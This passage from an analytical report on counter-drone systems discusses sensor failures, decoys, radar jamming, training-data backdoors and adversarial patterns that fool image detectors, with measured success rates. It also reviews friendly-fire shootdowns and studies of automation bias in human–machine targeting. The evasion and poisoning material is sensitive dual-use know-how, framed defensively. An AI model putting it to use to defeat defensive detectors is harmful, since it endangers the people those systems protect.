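The crew would see radar tracks that the camera repeatedly fails to confirm, clustered against one background or at one time of day. The software could give these failures too much weight as evidence of a bird. In the earlier Bayes example, a camera that found nothing lowered the probability of a drone from 2% to 0.1%. If poor contrast raises the camera's miss rate from 5% to 65%, the probability should fall only to 1.3%. The software can correct for this if someone has measured the miss rate in those conditions.

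A second camera at another site would capture the drone against a different background, and a camera that uses another spectral band may show it with better contrast. Either option adds equipment to buy, calibrate and maintain.

### Drones that look like birds

If a bird-like drone misleads both the radar and the camera, the system may log it as a bird and never alert anyone. An operator might still notice a "bird" that holds a straight course into a strong wind, flies when local birds roost or keeps returning to the same installation.

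Developers can add bird-like drones to the training data and use the whole flight path as evidence. These measures take observation time and produce more false alarms, even if no such drone ever appears. On the quiet day with about 2,000 other tracks, flagging 2% of them as suspicious birds would add 40 checks. At half a minute each, those checks would take 20 minutes of an operator's day.

### Glare and laser dazzling

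A camera pixel can register only a limited amount of light. When light from the sun or a laser exceeds that limit, the pixel reads as plain white, and light scattered inside the lens washes out the area around it. The detector then misses any drone in that area, even a large one close by. A strong enough laser can also damage the sensor permanently.

The operator would see a white patch or streaks while the radar continued to track normally. Software can calculate where the sun is, so glare from any other direction suggests a lamp, a reflection or a laser. Spots that remain after the light has gone suggest damage.

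The most general countermeasure to laser dazzling is a second camera some distance away, because one beam is unlikely to blind both. Long-wave thermal cameras also help, since their lenses block visible light. Optical filters can block a known laser colour, but they dim the picture and don't stop a laser of another colour. At a minimum, the camera's status messages should indicate when it is blinded.

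### False and jammed cues

Radar directs where a zoomed camera points, so an opponent can defeat the camera by interfering with the radar alone. Jamming can remove the radar cue or make it inaccurate, and false echoes can point the camera at empty sky. According to Ukrinform's summary of the AP investigation, some decoys carry a fitting that makes them look larger on radar, which could give them higher priority for camera inspection.

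If each look takes 10 seconds, 30 false tracks occupy one camera for five minutes. The quadcopter in the airbase example would cross the camera's range in 2 minutes 40 seconds.

Signs of radar interference include a burst of tracks that no other sensor confirms, noise along one bearing, and objects that change speed or direction faster than an aircraft could. A second radar at another site can expose many false tracks. The crew can also reserve some camera time for searching without radar cues, though they will then check fewer real cues. After a run of failed cues, the system should rate the radar as less reliable before it lowers its estimate of the threat.

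### Corrupted training data

An opponent who can alter the training pictures or labels could teach a detector to ignore a particular kind of drone. A backdoor is a more selective version, in which the detector behaves normally until a chosen feature appears in the image, and then gives the wrong answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors, which attackers implant during training, from attacks on a finished detector. It mentions two mitigation tools, DeepInspect and TABOR.

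Ordinary testing may not reveal a backdoor, because the test pictures don't contain its trigger. Cruder corruption might cause inconsistent labels on near-identical frames or unusually poor results on one supplier's pictures. But the public CST dataset also contains such label errors, so they don't prove sabotage.

Developers can guard against tampered training data by recording where every picture came from, having a second person check a sample of labels, and testing each new version of the detector on private pictures that no supplier has handled. These checks are slow, and pictures of military drones are scarce, so developers may be tempted to accept whatever they can find. There is no public evidence that anyone has corrupted a fielded counter-drone detector by tampering with its training data.

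### Patterns computed to mislead a detector

An adversarial pattern is designed by computer to make a detector less confident that it has found the object carrying the pattern. A program repeatedly changes a digital version of the pattern and keeps the changes that lower the detector's score. This usually requires access to the detector or a similar one.

Early results on patterns designed to fool image detectors often came from pasting the pattern into existing pictures. In the field, the pattern must still work after printing and at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. Most physical tests use vehicles or people, and there seems to be no published physical test of a small drone against the sky.

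Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured these losses for vehicles seen from above. In simulation, they counted how often a program that labels every pixel lost a vehicle it had previously found:

| Simulated condition | Success of the pattern |
|---|---|
| Camera 19–30 m up | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
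| 50–63 m | 3.6% |
| Within 10° of directly overhead | 28.9% |
| 30–40° off | 7.4% |
| 60–70° off | 0% |
| Morning light | 17.4% |
| Midday | 11.8% |
| Evening | 10.8% |

Distance and angle mattered far more than lighting. The height rows include only views from nearly overhead.

They then printed the pattern, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. The pattern succeeded in none of the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights. If the pairs are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)²¹. This chance is 5% when p = 13.3%, so rates up to 13.3% are compatible with the result at 95% confidence, including the simulated rate of 12.1%.

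The 21 pairs show only seven poses, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent trials would be. If the pattern has the same result in every pair showing a given pose, there are only seven independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 35%. The pattern did succeed in one of two usable pairs at a closer distance, outside the simulated range.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared the pattern with an ordinary decal of the same size. With one object detector in the simulation, the pattern succeeded 5.3% of the time and the ordinary decal 4.9%. Nearly all of the computed pattern's effect on that detector therefore came from covering part of the vehicle, which would not have been clear without the comparison.

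*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a stronger effect on full-size cars seen from about 40 and 60 m. In digital tests, patterns around the car reduced the detector's score by 86% on average, and patterns on the car reduced it by 73%. Outdoors, the patterns on the car were more effective. They reduced the score by 25% to 80%, while those around the car reduced it by 57% and 25% in two tests. Small changes in position and viewpoint probably disrupt a pattern that isn't attached to the object, and a pattern in the surroundings wouldn't move with a drone.

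These outdoor figures don't show how many cars went undetected. A score of 0.9 reduced to 20% of its original value becomes 0.18, below the 0.25 threshold in the German tests, but reduced to 75% it is still 0.68. The table of outdoor results also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested physical patterns on people in thermal images at close range. The patterns succeeded 94% of the time indoors, 82% in fields and 53% in urban surroundings. In distance tests, success fell from 98% at 2 m to 90% at 8 m. A pattern designed for fields worked only 31% of the time in a city.

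Success also depended heavily on the detector, ranging in their digital tests from 86% against RetinaNet to 24% against YOLOv8. They apparently developed the pattern against YOLOv5, so the low figure may be partly because they hadn't tailored it to YOLOv8.

These results don't transfer easily to small drones. Through the same lens, a person 1.7 m tall at 8 m spans about 600 times the angle of a quadcopter 0.35 m wide at 1 km. The quadcopter in the earlier example was only 6 pixels wide at that range, which leaves little room for any pattern. A drone with a 2.5 m wingspan would be 46 pixels wide at the same range, so larger attack drones are closer to the conditions of the vehicle tests. They too would bank and turn, showing the camera different sides.

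### Patterns against combined visible and thermal detectors

A second band should make deception harder, because a pattern that hides an object from one camera may not hide it from the other. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, using four image datasets of vehicles and people. On one dataset, COMO, a detector that combines both bands, scored 88% on mAP@50 without interference. When the researchers adapted patterns designed for visible-light cameras to both bands, the score fell to between 67% and 85%. Their own method reduced it to 22%.

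Besides adding a pattern, the software cut the object out of the thermal picture, filled the hole and pasted the object back slightly to one side, so that its position differed between the two bands. The paper presents this shift as a model of timing differences between cameras filming a moving scene, but it includes no physical test of an object that produces such a shift. The result is better evidence that combined detectors depend on alignment than that an opponent can defeat them in the field. Two lenses mounted side by side cause some misalignment even without an opponent.

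### Defending against computed patterns

A pattern meant to defeat detection might cause a detector's confidence score to drop sharply from one angle and recover when the drone turns, or cause two different detectors to disagree about a clear picture. Woo and Lee suggest checking for both unusual surface patterns and inconsistent scores over time. They also cite a benchmark in which accurately locating a pattern didn't reliably restore detection of the object.

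Adversarial training trains a detector on pictures with misleading patterns added but the correct labels kept. It cut the success rate of Zhu and colleagues' attack on YOLOv8 from 78% to 52%, while two methods of cleaning up the image or the network's features reduced it only to 73% and 75%. Adversarial training takes more computing and can make a detector less accurate on ordinary pictures, so developers need to recheck both error rates. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single defence handles every attack.

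Radar offers a more basic defence, because a printed pattern that confuses an image detector should not change the drone's speed or the radar echo from its propellers. This protection is lost if the system drops every radar track that the camera fails to confirm.

### Which threat deserves more attention

Chen and colleagues argue that patterns like theirs could help military equipment survive on the battlefield. This claim deserves attention mainly because one successful pattern could work against every copy of a detector, and many developers start from the same public models. An opponent may not need the exact model. In Zhu and colleagues' digital tests, an attack developed on YOLOv8 succeeded 91% of the time against one other detector and 59% against another.

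For small drones, decoys and poor visibility look like a much larger problem than printed patterns meant to fool the detector. An opponent can use a decoy without knowing how the detector works. The decoy can occupy every sensor at once, and the defender still uses up a shot on it when the camera classifies it correctly. Russia launched about 2,000 decoys in December 2025 alone. An opponent can also simply wait for fog. A printed pattern is less dependable, because it must keep working as the drone moves and may fail after the defender's next software update.

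A base with a limited budget should therefore first pay for more interceptors, a second viewpoint and software that detects when a camera is blinded. Testing a few patterns on a real drone during acceptance trials would cost little by comparison. If the patterns still worked at several hundred metres and from several angles, there would be a much stronger case for spending more on defences against them.

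## Misidentifications in service and what caused them

In most of the cases below, nobody had tried to deceive the system. Crews fired at what was probably a party balloon, at a friendly drone and at their own side's jets, often because the information that would have stopped them was faulty or held by someone else. No public account shows that a vision detector made any of these mistakes, or even that one was in use.

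Several of the cases involve ships, missile batteries or fighter pilots instead of counter-drone systems. They are still useful because those crews also had to classify and identify a track before deciding to fire, and investigators have described some of the failures in far more detail than any counter-drone incident. The cases are not a fair sample, because a crew that mistakes a bird for a drone but holds its fire doesn't make the news.

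### The laser firing near El Paso

In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired a high-energy laser at an object near Fort Bliss, an Army base in El Paso, Texas. The Pentagon had given the agency permission to use the weapon, and the operators believed the object was a Mexican drug cartel's drone.

Accounts differ on what happened next. In NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed US official said that CBP had shot down what now appeared to be a party balloon made of mylar, a thin metallised plastic. Two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also said the laser had brought down an object, and one called it a balloon. But Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the laser did not hit a target. ABC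 News couldn't establish whether there had been a second incident, so these accounts may not all describe the same firing. In public, the administration said only that cartel drones had entered US airspace and that the military had disabled them, and it offered no evidence.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it would fire the laser. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going and can blind a pilot. The FAA closed the airspace within 10 miles of El Paso and announced that the closure would last 10 days, but lifted it after nearly eight hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to other cities.

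If the balloon account is right, the crew misclassified the object and therefore believed it belonged to a cartel. A Homeland Security official had told Congress that sensors detect about 148 drones a day within 500 metres of the southern border. The border is about 3,100 km long, so that averages one drone a day for every 21 km, and the count may include a few balloons. Smugglers don't spread their flights evenly, but a crew at one site still can't assume that most of the small objects it tracks are drones, especially beside a city of nearly 700,000 people.

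Better machine vision could have helped here. In the 640-pixel, 2-degree view used earlier, a balloon 45 cm wide covers 8 pixels at 1 km and 17 at 500 m. A detector trained on pictures of balloons would have a chance of classifying such a blob correctly. The flight path may be a better clue than the picture, since a balloon drifts with the wind. A balloon also lacks the micro-Doppler signature that propellers produce. A laser weapon normally follows its target with a camera while it fires, so the crew probably had an image, but the published accounts don't describe one or identify who examined it.

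### The border agency's drone

About two weeks later, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone some 50 miles from the first firing. Members of Congress disclosed that the drone belonged to CBP. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA called it "seemingly threatening" and said it had been flying in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial flights. The Associated Press reported that the reason for firing was unclear. The FAA closed more airspace, this time without affecting commercial flights.

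The crew correctly classified the object as a drone but failed to identify it as CBP's, as in the example of the infantry company's quadcopter. A sharper picture would have helped only if the drone was a model that cartels don't use or had a visible marking. CBP knew it had a drone in the air, so a shared list of flights or a phone call could have prevented the loss.

By September the reported results were much better. Laser crews shot down three drones on 25 and 26 August in the Rio Grande Valley, at the other end of Texas from El Paso (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). US Northern Command called this the first high-energy laser strike on cartel-linked drones (Llanos, 2026, *U.S. Military Uses New Laser Technology to Down 'Cartel-Linked' Drones*). If so, the laser fired near El Paso in February did not hit a cartel-linked drone.

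Military officials told CBS News that the laser had downed 11 drones in less than two weeks and that about 75% fewer drones were probing that part of the border (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, 2026). They also said the military now coordinated regularly with the FAA.

To calculate an error rate from the 11 drones shot down, an outsider would need to know how many objects the crews fired at, what each turned out to be, and how the military established that the drones belonged to cartels. Even if all 11 identifications were correct, that would be weak evidence of reliability. By the same calculation as for the printed patterns, 11 correct in a row is compatible at 95% confidence with an error rate of up to 24%. The fall in drone activity also covers a very short period, and some smugglers may have moved elsewhere.

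### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a one-way attack drone hit Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring dozens. US officials first told reporters that the defenders may have confused it with an American drone returning to the base at about the same time. Within days, officials also described an early assessment that the attacking drone had flown too low for the base to detect. Both explanations came early, from unnamed officials, and carry less weight than an investigation's findings.

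In the first account, the crew tracked the object, correctly classified it as a drone and then wrongly identified it as friendly. This mistake is easy to make when almost every approaching drone is friendly. Suppose a base recovers ten of its own drones a day and is attacked by a single drone once every 100 days. A crew that treats every approaching drone as friendly will be right 1,000 times out of 1,001. A camera might have helped if the two drones had different silhouettes, such as a delta wing on one and long straight wings on the other.

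In the second account, the system failed at detection. Without a radar track to cue a camera, even a perfect vision detector would have been pointing somewhere else. The base would have needed a sensor that could find low-flying drones, such as a radar on a mast or a wide-angle camera that searches by itself. The base would therefore buy quite different equipment depending on which account it accepted.

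### USS Gettysburg

On 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to protect the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had just struck Houthi forces in Yemen for the first time, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. At 23:23 UTC, the crew detected two approaching tracks. Both were US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier, but the crew identified the first as a Houthi cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which summarises the Navy's investigation.

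According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), the leading jet was flying at 300 knots, passing 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier for landing. The cruiser launched its first missile within a minute or two of detecting the tracks, and a second about 40 seconds later. The crew of the leading jet ejected before the missile reached it. The other pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one to two aircraft lengths behind.

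Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The equipment that should have identified the jets had been failing for some time. Shukla reports that the ship's log for the previous week recorded an average of 11 faults a day in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and the system failed five more times in the five hours before the engagement. The crew reset it each time and did not report the failures up the chain of command. Link 16, the data network that lets ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter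 land, and did not restore it until shortly before the engagement. The early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar too.

A shift change made matters worse. The operators who took over while the jets were returning did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw the jets as unknown contacts. Others on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

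A missing IFF reply is evidence only if the equipment works, just as a camera's failure to detect a drone is evidence only if the camera works. Suppose a hostile missile never replies and a friendly jet fails to reply 2% of the time. A missing reply then has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of a missile. If the prior odds of a missile were 1 to 10, they rise to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. But if the ship's own equipment fails half the time, friendly jets appear not to reply 51% of the time, so the ratio is only about 2 and the probability of a missile is about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depended on whether the operators knew of the fault.

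Investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as a sufficient excuse. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted the crew for trusting the ship's technology too much. The next section covers experiments on this kind of trust. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises crew members' failure to challenge the decision forcefully and the lack of joint training. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing for that night's strike, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters.

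Still, Navy officials told TWZ that they had found the IFF problem across the fleet and had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other warships use.

A long-range thermal camera might have prevented the shootdown. An F/A-18F has a wingspan of 13.6 m, so at 10 km it would be about 25 pixels wide in the 2-degree view, while a cruise missile with 3 m wings would be 5 or 6 pixels wide. Since the radar supplies the distance, software could have flagged the object as far too wide to be a missile. This assumes clear air, a precise cue and someone looking at the result. The last assumption may not have held, because the carrier was already talking to the leading jet and the first missile was still fired.

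### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) gave the first official explanation, which was that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

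The phrase "air defences" suggested missiles fired from the ground, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated a Kuwaiti Patriot battery as probably responsible. But by 3 March, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the incident no longer considered ground fire the leading theory and suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that blames a Kuwaiti F/A-18 for all three losses. Months later, Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still called the claim that one fighter shot down all three uncorroborated. Citing the incident as a failure of automated air defence would have meant relying on the ground-fire theory, which lasted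 about a day.

The investigation's outcome was still not public in late September. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service counts all three jets as lost to friendly fire, but that public information doesn't fully explain why the Kuwaiti side misidentified them.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air-defence mission should first interrogate the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, move close enough to identify it by eye. Even an aircraft with its transponder off isn't a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. It isn't known whether the F-15Es had their transponders on. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage in which the Kuwaiti pilot seems to fire on at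 least one of the jets from within visual range. If the footage is genuine, the pilot could probably have recognised the aircraft.

Kuwaiti forces had good reason to expect Iranian aircraft. The day before the shootdowns, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* notes that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian strike aircraft the same week. In June, three Iranian pilots, who have an obvious interest in taking credit, claimed on state television that they had bombed a US camp in Kuwait from two F-5 jets and that the resulting confusion had caused the shootdowns.

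Identification clearly failed. Classification may have failed too, but nobody has disclosed what the pilot thought the targets were. A vision detector could in principle be more useful here than against a quadcopter, because both sides may fly the same quadcopter, whereas Iran has no F-15s. Recognising the aircraft type would have been enough to hold fire, though a trained pilot should be able to do so at visual range without software.

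The United States lost another jet to friendly fire on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It is too early to say which step in the targeting process failed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automated classification did play a part in an older case. On 22 March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery guarding Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning there from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to Shukla, a US board found that the battery had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, and had fired in self-defence. The jet's IFF was probably not working. A Patriot also shot down a US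 Navy F/A-18 in April 2003.

A separate British inquiry criticised the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles and the rules for engaging them. It also found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider picture of the airspace. Nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area, so a deliberate pause might have let the system correct itself or given the crew time to check the track by other means.

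In the most extreme case of the base-rate problem, the enemy fires no anti-radiation missiles, so every alarm for one is false, however rarely the software makes the mistake. A crew trained mainly on simulated attacks may never learn this, because alarms in the simulator are usually correct. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who thought the training battles were so crowded that "all it trains you to do is just react".

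A better camera would have done little without different rules and training. It might have shown that the target was an aircraft, not a missile, but a crew that believes a missile is seconds away from its radar won't want to wait for a picture.

### Comparing the causes

The firing near El Paso is the only case in which better classification alone might well have prevented the mistake. Better classification would have changed nothing for the border agency's drone. In the table, "coordination" covers information that one unit had and another needed, and "authority" covers who could order or stop the shot.

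| Case | Classification | Identification | Coordination | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser near El Paso, February 2026 | Failed, if the object was a balloon | Wrong as a result: the crew assumed a cartel drone | Failed: CBP did not tell the FAA | The Pentagon had given permission |
| Border agency drone, February 2026 | Correct | Failed | Probably failed: CBP knew about the flight | No known failure |
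| Tower 22, January 2024 | Correct in the first account; never reached in the second | Failed in the first account; never reached in the second | Unclear | Unclear |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Failed: the crew took a jet for a missile | Failed: IFF faults left the jets "unknown" | Failed: the crew did not report the faults or have the full flight plan | Failed: no cease-fire order for almost five minutes |
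| F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Unknown | Failed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tornado, March 2003 | Failed: the battery took a jet for a missile | Failed: the jet's IFF probably did not work | Failed: the battery lacked a wider picture of the airspace | The British inquiry criticised the rules for firing |

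## Dividing the decision between operator and machine

The captain of the Gettysburg decided when to fire, and the ship still fired missiles at friendly jets. A person's approval prevents a mistake only if that person has the time and information to notice it.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a "human on the loop", the system can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both phrases describe only the decision to fire. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, so a system can be automatic in one function and manual in another. These are three common arrangements:

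| Function | Approval of each engagement | Supervised automatic fire | Fully automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue the camera | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Machine; the operator checks | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Operator, using flight plans and friendly signals | Machine, by rules that a commander set earlier | Machine, by rules that a commander set earlier |
| Approve | Operator, for each target | Commander, in advance, for an area and a period | Commander, in advance, for an area and a period |
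| Fire | Operator or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Stop | Operator, by refusing or breaking off | Operator, by veto | Nobody in time to save a given target |

An operator might also mark a track as hostile and leave the software to choose when to fire, or a gunner might pull the trigger on a target the software chose. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the US think tank CSIS, argues that the program that combines sensor reports and assigns targets can be the part that selects them, even if it runs far from the weapon. A gunner who fires at whatever the program assigns is in the loop for firing but has little part in identification.

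### How current guns and interceptors divide the functions

The US Army's BLADE adds a radar and fire-control software to a remotely operated machine gun on an armoured vehicle. *BLADE cuts down drones at Project Flytrap 4.0* (Rider, 2025), an Army account of a trial in Poland, describes how the system tracks the drone and continually recalculates where to aim while a gunner operates the weapon. In training scenarios, a second program classified the tracks and recommended engagements to the vehicle's commander. During live fire, soldiers hit several drones at 500 to 800 m, two of them within seconds of each other. The account doesn't give the number missed.

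A Ukrainian turret that entered combat in 2026 leaves less to the operator. It detects the drone, tracks it, calculates its path and aims, and the operator confirms with one press of a button, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026), which cites the Ukrainian defence ministry. More than ten units were using it by May. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* describes pressing that button as the operator's only job. Neither account explains the more important matter of what the operator sees before pressing it.

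Sky Sentinel, another Ukrainian turret, can fire without an operator's command. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes a $150,000 heavy machine gun that detects, tracks and engages drones autonomously, though only at short range and less well in bad weather. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government platform, any drone or missile approaching a city automatically becomes a target. In effect, the system selects targets by location and direction instead of identifying them, which is safe only if friendly drones stay out of the area.

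Weapons that engage targets automatically are much older than modern vision detectors. The Phalanx gun, which protects warships from missiles and aircraft that get past other defences, went into production in 1978. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and the final check for a kill as automatic functions, and the Federation of American Scientists adds that the crew can override them. But Phalanx has an easier identification problem than a counter-drone gun at an airbase, because few friendly objects resemble an incoming anti-ship missile, while many resemble a hostile quadcopter.

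Interceptor drones vary just as much, so a buyer can't tell from the name of such a weapon who makes which decision. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, Bower and Martire (2026), two US soldiers who took a Ukrainian course on the P1-SUN interceptor, describe an almost entirely manual system. A navigator with a map tablet talks the pilot onto the target, and the pilot flies by video. The Surveyor interceptor, by contrast, can operate autonomously or under remote control, according to Militarnyi's *Merops Counter-Drone System Gains Integration With Various Radars*.

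The percentage of an interception that is automated is not a very useful measure of human control. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* (2026), an AI-incident database entry with a machine-written summary, describes an interceptor that automates 95% of the interception. A person still controls the most important step if the remaining 5% is the decision to attack, but may control very little if it is the launch.

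### Two time budgets

The time available for a decision is

(range when the radar confirms the track − minimum range) / speed − processing time − effector time

The minimum range is the closest distance at which stopping the drone still protects the target. The effector time runs from the order to fire until the drone is stopped. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Interceptor | Gun |
|---|---|---|
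| Drone's speed | 50 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Range when the radar confirms the track | 3 km | 600 m |
| Time until the drone arrives | 60 s | 20 s |
| Less: flight inside the minimum range | 10 s (500 m) | 3.3 s (100 m) |
| Less: camera and classification | 6 s | 6 s |
| Less: effector | 10 s | 2 s |
| Left for the decision | 34 s | about 9 s |

Increasing range is the easiest way to gain time to decide. In the interceptor case, each extra kilometre adds 20 seconds, while a jet drone flying at 100 metres per second would reduce the time from 34 seconds to 9. In the gun case, a decision that takes the full 9 seconds lets the drone come to about 160 metres before the gun fires. For the gun to hit it at 500 metres with the same time to decide, the radar would have to confirm the track at about 1 km.

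If ten drones arrive together, one operator has 34 seconds for all of them, or 3.4 seconds each, assuming the system can examine all ten at once and has enough interceptors ready. A single zoomed camera that needs 6 seconds per drone would examine only six before the crew has to give its last order, 40 seconds after the tracks appear. Automating the approval would not give the camera time to examine the other four.

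A second operator would double the time available to check each drone, provided the two divide the tracks clearly. If both check the same drone while another goes unchecked, the second operator adds little.

### Whether operators catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person completed ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from details such as the shape of its wing tips. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

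People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. So having some background in AI may make people more willing to follow its advice than having little or none.

But changing an answer was often sensible, because some of the advice was right. In practice rounds without a time limit, people identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice, so the 23% does not measure bias.

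Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier pictures, the public switched to the AI's answer in 18.2% of the trials where it was wrong, and the cadets in 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The raw rates, 9.0% and 3.9%, are lower because they also count trials in which the AI was right.

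For a counter-drone crew, it is more useful to know how often a wrong label overturns a correct judgement. When there are only two possible answers, wrong advice can sway only people who were right at first. The public got 52% of the practice pictures right and the cadets 77%. If each group did as well in the timed trials as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 35% of the public's correct answers and 11% of the cadets'. Training probably explains part of that difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

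The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although its advice was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It also means that an operator may relax because of a supplier's false claim.

People can also be too reluctant to follow a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it probably includes people who were already right and had nothing to change. The number of trials behind it roughly equals all the easier trials with AI advice. In a clearer, real case, the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's Aegis combat system.

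An Australian experiment used a task closer to a gunner's job. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners watching a checkpoint by camera and decide whether to shoot a person who appeared. Labels like those of a vision detector were correct, wrong or absent. Cadets made the right decision 77.6% of the time with clear video (54 cadets) and 69.4% of the time with blurred video (27 cadets). The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group.

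The study had too few participants to rule out an effect of the labels. In one set of blurred clips, an estimated 90% of decisions about an armed man in uniform were correct with a correct label, compared with 70% with no label, but this difference might be due to chance. In the clear version of those clips, many cadets shot at someone holding an oddly shaped camera, and correct labels made no measurable difference. A correct label does little to help a gunner who fails to trust it over a mistaken first impression.

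Wider research suggests that automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found evidence of the bias and four that found none. All four of the studies that found no evidence used experts on realistic tasks, but few of the other nine did. Evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which a time limit made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely less.

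None of these experiments used counter-drone operators. The aircraft experiments tested only whether people accept wrong advice, so they couldn't show whether someone would notice a drone that the machine missed. A better detector may make both problems worse, because a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when aids were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied.

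### What the operator has to see

An alert that shows only a box on a map, the word "hostile" and a button gives the operator nothing to check. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws on European trials of several suppliers' systems. It recommends that every high-priority alert include a compact "evidence bundle" showing the map, the latest camera frame, any radio identification and a short track history in one place. The paper reports that such bundles led to quicker and more confident verification, but it gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

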